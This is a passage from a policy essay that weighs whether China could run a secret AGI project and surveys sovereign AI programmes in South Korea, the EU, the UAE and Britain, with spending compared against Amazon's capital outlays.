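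American Affairs probably has the best summary of China's position in 2026, which is that the central government is supporting several approaches and has not settled on one. Chinese leaders could order an AGI project later without contradicting anything they have published so far.

### What a secret programme would need

Sheehan accepts that the public focus on applications could be a smokescreen and that a hidden AGI programme "can't be ruled out". CSET warns that the United States and its allies have no reliable system for tracking Chinese progress in AI. Outsiders cannot see classified budgets, military laboratories or the leadership's private discussions, and they cannot easily find out where smuggled chips go or what private companies do for the army.

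A state-led AI project in China could be hidden from the public but not from American intelligence agencies, which could know much more about Chinese AI than any published study shows. Likewise, China kept its nuclear bomb programme from the public until its first test in October 1964, but American spy satellites had photographed the test site, and the US secretary of state had said weeks earlier that a test might be coming.

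A programme big enough to overtake the American companies would need a lot of compute, and China has little to spare. In May 2025 the country had about 15 percent of the world's AI computing-cluster performance, against 75 percent for the United States. Suppose a secret project took a quarter of China's share:

0.25 × 15 = 3.75 percent of the world total

75 ÷ 3.75 = 20

The United States would have twenty times as much compute. But several American companies share that total, and the estimate would leave out secret data centres, so the gap between a Chinese project and its nearest American rival could be much smaller. DeepSeek also showed how much a team can do with limited compute. Still, the government would find it hard to take a quarter of China's AI chips from Alibaba, Moonshot and their customers without anyone noticing.

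China would find it harder to hide the researchers than the chips. Most of its best AI engineers trained at private companies, and many publish their work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be building a bomb. Chinese AI laboratories, by contrast, still release papers and models that anyone can study.

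A small research programme, or a plan to merge the companies in an emergency, would leave few such traces. The government could nationalise AI research in a single move, as it does in the *AI 2027* scenario. It already decides who may travel and invest, and Chinese courts could not stop it the way the US Supreme Court stopped Truman. The absence of a visible project is therefore weaker evidence about 2028 in China than in the United States.

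### Does every province need AI?

Much of Chinese AI policy depends on local officials competing with one another, not just on the country carrying out Beijing's orders. These officials win promotion by showing results in whatever field the leadership favours, so many of them copy the same ideas.

In July 2025 Xi himself complained about provinces' investments in artificial intelligence, computing power and electric vehicles, asking, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" Earlier that year *MIT Technology Review* cited Chinese media reports that as much as 80 percent of newly built computing capacity was idle. Developers were short of good chips while local governments had buildings full of chips that nobody wanted to rent. A central project would have put the chips where the best researchers could use them.

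Money is also tighter now. China's government revenue fell from about 25 percent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 percent in 2025, largely because local governments earn much less from selling land. Private investment in Chinese AI companies dropped from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, according to the figures Sheehan uses. During an earlier boom, China's share of global equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes that boom to plentiful capital, fierce rivalry between local governments, and companies whose interests matched Beijing's, and argues that this combination suits today's AI poorly.

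The companies also compete hard. They hire each other's staff, undercut each other's prices and give models away to win users. Regulators do not always treat them as national champions. In September, the internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over suspected transfers of user requests involving Anthropic's Claude.

Chinese policy can still succeed despite these problems. The solar panel and electric car industries went through the same duplication, and China now leads the world in both. Sheehan thinks campaigns like AI Plus can succeed overall even when many individual projects are useless. Central planning has also worked in some places. Guizhou's data centres serve companies on the coast, although American Affairs notes that Beijing did not assign the province that role. Guizhou had cheap hydroelectric power and a cool climate, but little else to offer the industry.

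The objection that governments lack coherence is fairly strong in China's case, at least against the idea of a single AGI project. Merging DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu would mean overruling the companies and the cities that subsidise them. Beijing has far more power to do this than Washington, and it was willing to hurt its technology companies in a crackdown that began in 2020. But a merger would damage the competition that has kept China only a few months behind. Singer and Sheehan (2025) find in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese policy has moved back and forth between control and growth since 2017, depending on how leaders judge the economy and China's technological position. The controls of 2026 look like a turn towards control, which an economic slump could reverse.

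### Each side's evidence about the other

Fear of a rival's project can help create one, as happened with chips. The US restricted chip sales to China because it worried about Chinese AI, and the restrictions did more than any Chinese plan to make self-sufficiency urgent for Beijing. Chan expects the controls to slow China's AI in the near term but perhaps speed up its chip industry later. US policy did much to bring about a real "Manhattan Project-like" chip programme in China, which Americans can now point to.

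The same thing could happen with AGI, on weaker evidence. The US commission called for an American programme in 2024 without showing that China was trying to build AGI. The Wire China observes that commissions and prominent think tanks have urged Washington to start an AGI Manhattan Project, but that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". If Congress funded such a programme anyway, Chinese officials would have a strong argument for one of their own, and the claim that China is racing towards AGI would come true.

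There is less evidence that Chinese officials cite a supposed American project, though China's commerce ministry did mention other countries' export controls when it proposed its own. *Human survival risk and frontier AI research* (Yu, 2026), a column for the Chinese website Sina, presents Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* as describing the start of a technology contest between states. Chinese readers can therefore get the idea that the US government will mobilise from Aschenbrenner's forecast, whether or not it does.

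Translation makes misunderstanding more likely in both directions. Americans can read "general-purpose AI" in a Chinese plan as AGI. Since September, US agencies have been calling ordinary software "Super Intelligence". A Chinese official who saw that the Department of Energy was making awards "to Advance Super Intelligence" could easily conclude that The Project had begun, though the awards were for ordinary scientific research.

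Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November and said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that both sides wanted people to stay involved in military decisions. China's account of the meeting is short and gives little more detail.

Under the illustrative payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap*, Washington would need to be more than eight in nine (about 89 percent) sure that China was racing before starting a race itself. The public evidence on China falls far short of that. But a president who valued winning more would need far less proof, and might act on half a sentence in a five-year plan.

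## Sovereign AI programmes in other countries

Most governments cannot outspend the American AI companies, and they worry more about depending on the United States and China than about racing them. When the US Commerce Department put Anthropic's Fable 5 under export controls in June 2026, customers in Seoul, Berlin and London lost access to the model within hours, and their governments had no say. The remedy is usually called "sovereign AI", which means having models or compute that no foreign government can cut off.

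Sovereignty in this sense comes in degrees. A country that rents an American model can lose access almost immediately. A country that trains its own model on Nvidia chips can keep both the model and the chips if the United States stops selling to it, but will struggle to build the next model. Downloading a Chinese open model is cheaper than either option, and the copy can't be taken back, but the developer has no obligation to release a better one.

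### South Korea's knockout contest

In June 2025 South Korea's science ministry launched a contest to build a general-purpose national foundation model. It chose five teams, lent them chips and set a target of at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. After each round it would drop some teams and concentrate its help on the rest. Naver and Kakao, the country's best-known internet companies, are both out, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage lead the three remaining teams.

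In the second round, in August 2026, the ministry eliminated Motif Technologies, another start-up, even though it had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. Motif demanded to see the detailed scores (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The index counted for only 25 points out of 100, and most of the rest came from experts and users, who found Motif's model less practical. A ministry that wants hospitals and factories to use a model might sensibly choose a less capable but more practical one, though that is an odd choice if the goal is to reach the frontier.

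The sums were also small. Each surviving team got about 1,000 chips for six months, worth around 40 billion won, or $30 million (Ahn, 2026, *Three 'national AI' teams to get 120 billion won of GPU support*). Amazon's capital spending for 2026 comes to about $600 million a day, so it spends $30 million in little more than an hour.

South Korea changed its plan because of Claude Mythos Preview. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said in October that global competition had entered a completely different phase since Anthropic announced the model in April. The government now proposes to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in a separate frontier project starting in March 2027, and companies must match the money. The government would take shares, possibly in a new company, so that the public gets some of the returns. About 3.9 trillion won, more than four fifths of the state's money,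 would buy 10,000 Vera Rubin chips from Nvidia, an American company, and the rest would buy training data, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*.

Events in South Korea were quite close to those Aschenbrenner predicted for the United States. A frightening model appeared, officials decided that AI was vital to national security, and they proposed that the state help build it. Vice Minister Ryu told reporters that the planned model would be a national security and strategic asset (Ahn, 2026, *Vice Minister Ryu: national model project will continue*). In Washington, the same frightening model led to a system for reviewing releases. The obvious difference is that the United States already had several companies at the frontier and South Korea had none.

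South Korea's ambitions are more modest than Aschenbrenner's. Ryu said competing on equal terms with the American companies would be unrealistic, but the project could aim to come close to China's best open models. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to define its goal more precisely, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". Others doubt that the country needs both programmes, since users would probably choose the stronger model (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

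The politics have been messy too. The ministry first planned to give the frontier work to the contest's two winners. Each would have received ten times as many chips as before, and the ministry worried about accusations of favouritism, so it decided to hold a new competition and buy shares instead of giving grants. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition legislator, put the full cost at 16 trillion won, including 11 trillion from private investors, and asked whether the government would pressure businesses to pay. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replied that the president had not ordered the project (Seo, 2026, *Bae: frontier AI was not a presidential order*).

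South Korea's National Assembly passed a record 825 trillion won budget on 2 December after a last-minute deal between the main parties (The Korea Times, 2026, *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027*). The ministry had planned to invite bids as soon as the budget passed and to choose around February who gets the investment (Lee, 2026, *Government to open 'frontier AI' call in December*). If the final budget kept the 4.7 trillion won, the project will start about eleven months after Mythos Preview appeared. That is a slower start than Operation Warp Speed's but much faster than the atomic bomb project's.

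South Korea also directs AI through the rules for a free public chatbot service called AI for Everyone. Companies must run at least half of the service on Korean models that meet the government's standard, and no more than 20 percent on foreign models (Seo, 2026, *Telecoms companies and Kakao bid for 'AI for Everyone'*). These rules guarantee Korean developers some customers even if their models are worse. The US government has no similar service for the public.

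### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union is funding data centres for training AI models. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the plan for these AI "gigafactories" in February 2025. The Commission said each would have around 100,000 advanced chips, ten times as many as South Korea wants to buy. The call for bids did not open until the end of July 2026.

The EU wants to raise over €10 billion of public money for AI gigafactories, including contributions from member states, and hopes this will attract another €20 billion from private investors (Telecompaper, *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*). The chips will still be American, and only about €1 billion is committed so far (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*), an amount Amazon spends in about two days.

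The EU increased the number of sites from five to seven after many places expressed interest. Adding sites is good politics in a union of 27 countries but probably bad for building a frontier model, because the largest training runs benefit from having a great many chips close together. The full €30 billion would average a little over €4 billion a site.

The governments involved choose the sites, help pay for them, and can reserve computing time for researchers and small companies, but they don't choose what users train. Plans for a common European frontier model are much vaguer. In October 2025 the Commission promised a "Frontier AI Initiative" to bring Europe's leading developers together, but the gigafactory money is for computing capacity, not for a model.

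European countries have shown that they can build public supercomputers together. JUPITER, in Germany, is among the ten most powerful supercomputers in the world, and a second European machine of its class should arrive in France in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). But JUPITER has only about 24,000 Nvidia chips, which AI developers share with climate scientists and physicists.

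### Abu Dhabi's money and Washington's chips

In the United Arab Emirates, the state and the AI industry are hard to separate. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, chairs both the technology company G42 and MGX, a state-backed fund that has invested in Stargate, OpenAI and xAI. A government research institute in Abu Dhabi makes the Falcon models, one of which briefly led a popular ranking of open models in 2023. Falcon is clearly a state-led AI project, though it has not kept up with the best Chinese models.

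The UAE's largest AI project depends on the United States. In May 2025 the two governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, which will use Nvidia chips and be operated by OpenAI and Oracle. By industry estimates, a gigawatt of AI data centres costs roughly $50 billion, so the whole campus might cost $250 billion, a little more than Amazon will spend in 2026. Nobody has published how much of that would come from the Emirati state.

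The US government decides whether the UAE gets the chips. G42 removed Chinese equipment from its systems to win American trust before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved a first batch of chips for the company, equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest processors, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. The Emirati government has great control over its own companies, but the US government could stop its main project from growing, so this is hardly sovereign AI by the strict definition. Emirati leaders seem to be betting that the US will be reluctant to cut them off if they own part of the American AI industry and house some of its computers.

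### Britain buys expertise

Britain produced a frontier AI company, the London laboratory DeepMind, but lost it when Google bought the lab in 2014. The government can now block such sales on security grounds, though it can't undo that one.

Britain's Sovereign AI Unit, which ministers announced in 2025 with up to £500 million, is meant to help British companies become important in some part of the AI industry. It can invest in them, give them computing time and pay for data that nobody else would collect. One early project, OpenBind, is producing data on how drugs attach to proteins. The unit isn't trying to build a rival to Claude or ChatGPT, and its budget equals about one day of Amazon's capital spending. In September 2025 Microsoft promised to spend $30 billion in Britain over four years, about 45 times the unit's budget.

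The AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is more unusual because the government employs its researchers directly, sets their goals and has recruited some of them from the leading laboratories. It spends about £66 million a year testing models built by others and studying how to make AI safer. It gives ministers access to staff who understand frontier models, and the American testing centre has struggled to keep such people. But the institute relies on American companies to let it test their models before release, and it can't block a release.

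| Programme | What the state directs | What it gets from abroad | Public money | Time Amazon takes to spend as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's frontier project | The goal, the choice of companies and a shareholding | Nvidia chips | $3.5 billion proposed | 6 days |
| EU gigafactories | Sites and some access | Mostly American chips | Over €10 billion sought, about €1 billion committed | 19 days for the full sum, 2 for the commitment |
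| Stargate UAE | Land, energy and investment | Nvidia chips, with OpenAI and Oracle as operators | Not published | About 12 weeks for the first gigawatt, whoever pays |
| Britain's Sovereign AI Unit | Investments and research data | Nvidia chips for public supercomputers | Up to £500 million | 1 day |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Research and testing | Access to American models | About £66 million a year | 3 to 4 hours |

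### Is a national project too big for most countries?

At 0.4 percent of output, the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year, Britain would spend about $16 billion a year on AI, South Korea about $8 billion and the UAE little more than $2 billion. The EU as a whole would spend

0.004 × $21 trillion = $84 billion a year

Only the EU figure is comparable to the spending of one big American technology company, and even that is well below Meta's total for 2026. South Korea would have to spend more than a tenth of its GDP to match Amazon. On these numbers, even if its leaders were very frightened, none of these countries could match the American industry on its own.

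But much of what Amazon builds is to serve customers around the world, and a government that wanted a strong model for its army, hospitals and civil service would need far less, as DeepSeek's success suggests. South Korea's plan is also a serious effort for a country of its size. If private investors add 11 trillion won, the total would be about $12 billion, or 0.6 percent of the country's annual output. That is a larger share than the Manhattan Project took in any one year, though the companies may spread their spending over several years.

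Scale probably stops these countries from leading the field, but not from staying about a year behind it. Whether that is worth billions depends on what a government fears. A country that mainly wants to keep its services running if Washington cuts off its access to American AI could download a Chinese open model for free and spend the money on chips to run it, but it would have to trust a model whose training it can't inspect. A country that fears AI-enabled hacking has a stronger reason to want the newest abilities, and Bae gave cybersecurity as one of his reasons for the frontier project.

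Another way for a country to avoid being cut off is to make something other countries need. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the advanced memory in Nvidia's AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines used to produce advanced chips. Neither country gained this position through a national AI project, but it may protect them better than a national model that is a year out of date. The chip boom has also swelled South Korea's tax revenue.

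### A CERN for AI

Countries too small to develop advanced AI alone could share a laboratory. Twelve European countries founded CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva, in 1954 because none of them could match American accelerators alone. People have called for a "CERN for AI" since at least 2017, when the psychologist Gary Marcus proposed one, but they mean very different things by the term.

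Von der Leyen used the phrase for the gigafactories, which would give scientists and companies shared machines. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposed an actual laboratory with its own researchers and compute, which would help Europe catch up with the American companies. It estimated that the laboratory would need €30–35 billion in its first three years. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed something far more drastic in 2023, a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI, so the American companies would have to stop developing it.

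CERN is cheap compared with advanced AI. Its annual budget is around $1.5 billion, which Amazon spends in less than three days. CERN also publishes its results, and a discovery like the Higgs boson can't be sold or used in a cyberattack. Members of a similar AI laboratory would have to agree on who could hold the model's weights, whose companies could profit from it and whose armies could use it. France and Germany might manage that, but it would be much harder for a group that included both the United States and China.

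Joint projects also tend to be slow. The members of ITER, an international fusion experiment in France, signed their agreement in 2006, and research operations are not due to start until 2034. European governments had more success with Airbus, which they backed from 1970 to avoid depending on American airliners. It now outsells Boeing, but it did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing in a year until 2003. A group of countries that took 33 years to catch up in AI would be far too late for any of the dates in this debate.

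### More control over less

However, a state can direct its own AI without having the best in the world. Smaller countries often score higher than the United States on the six measures of state control. Abu Dhabi owns its model developers, and the British government employs its model testers. The South Korean government would set the goal of the country's frontier project, provide much of the money and own part of the result. If the project goes ahead as planned, it will be a state-led national project, which no US programme yet is.

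These governments direct AI development more than the American government does, partly because their companies need the help. When Ryu's ministry asked the contestants how South Korea could compete at the frontier, they said it would take a pooled effort of this kind. American companies have had little reason to say the same while investors are willing to pay for their data centres.
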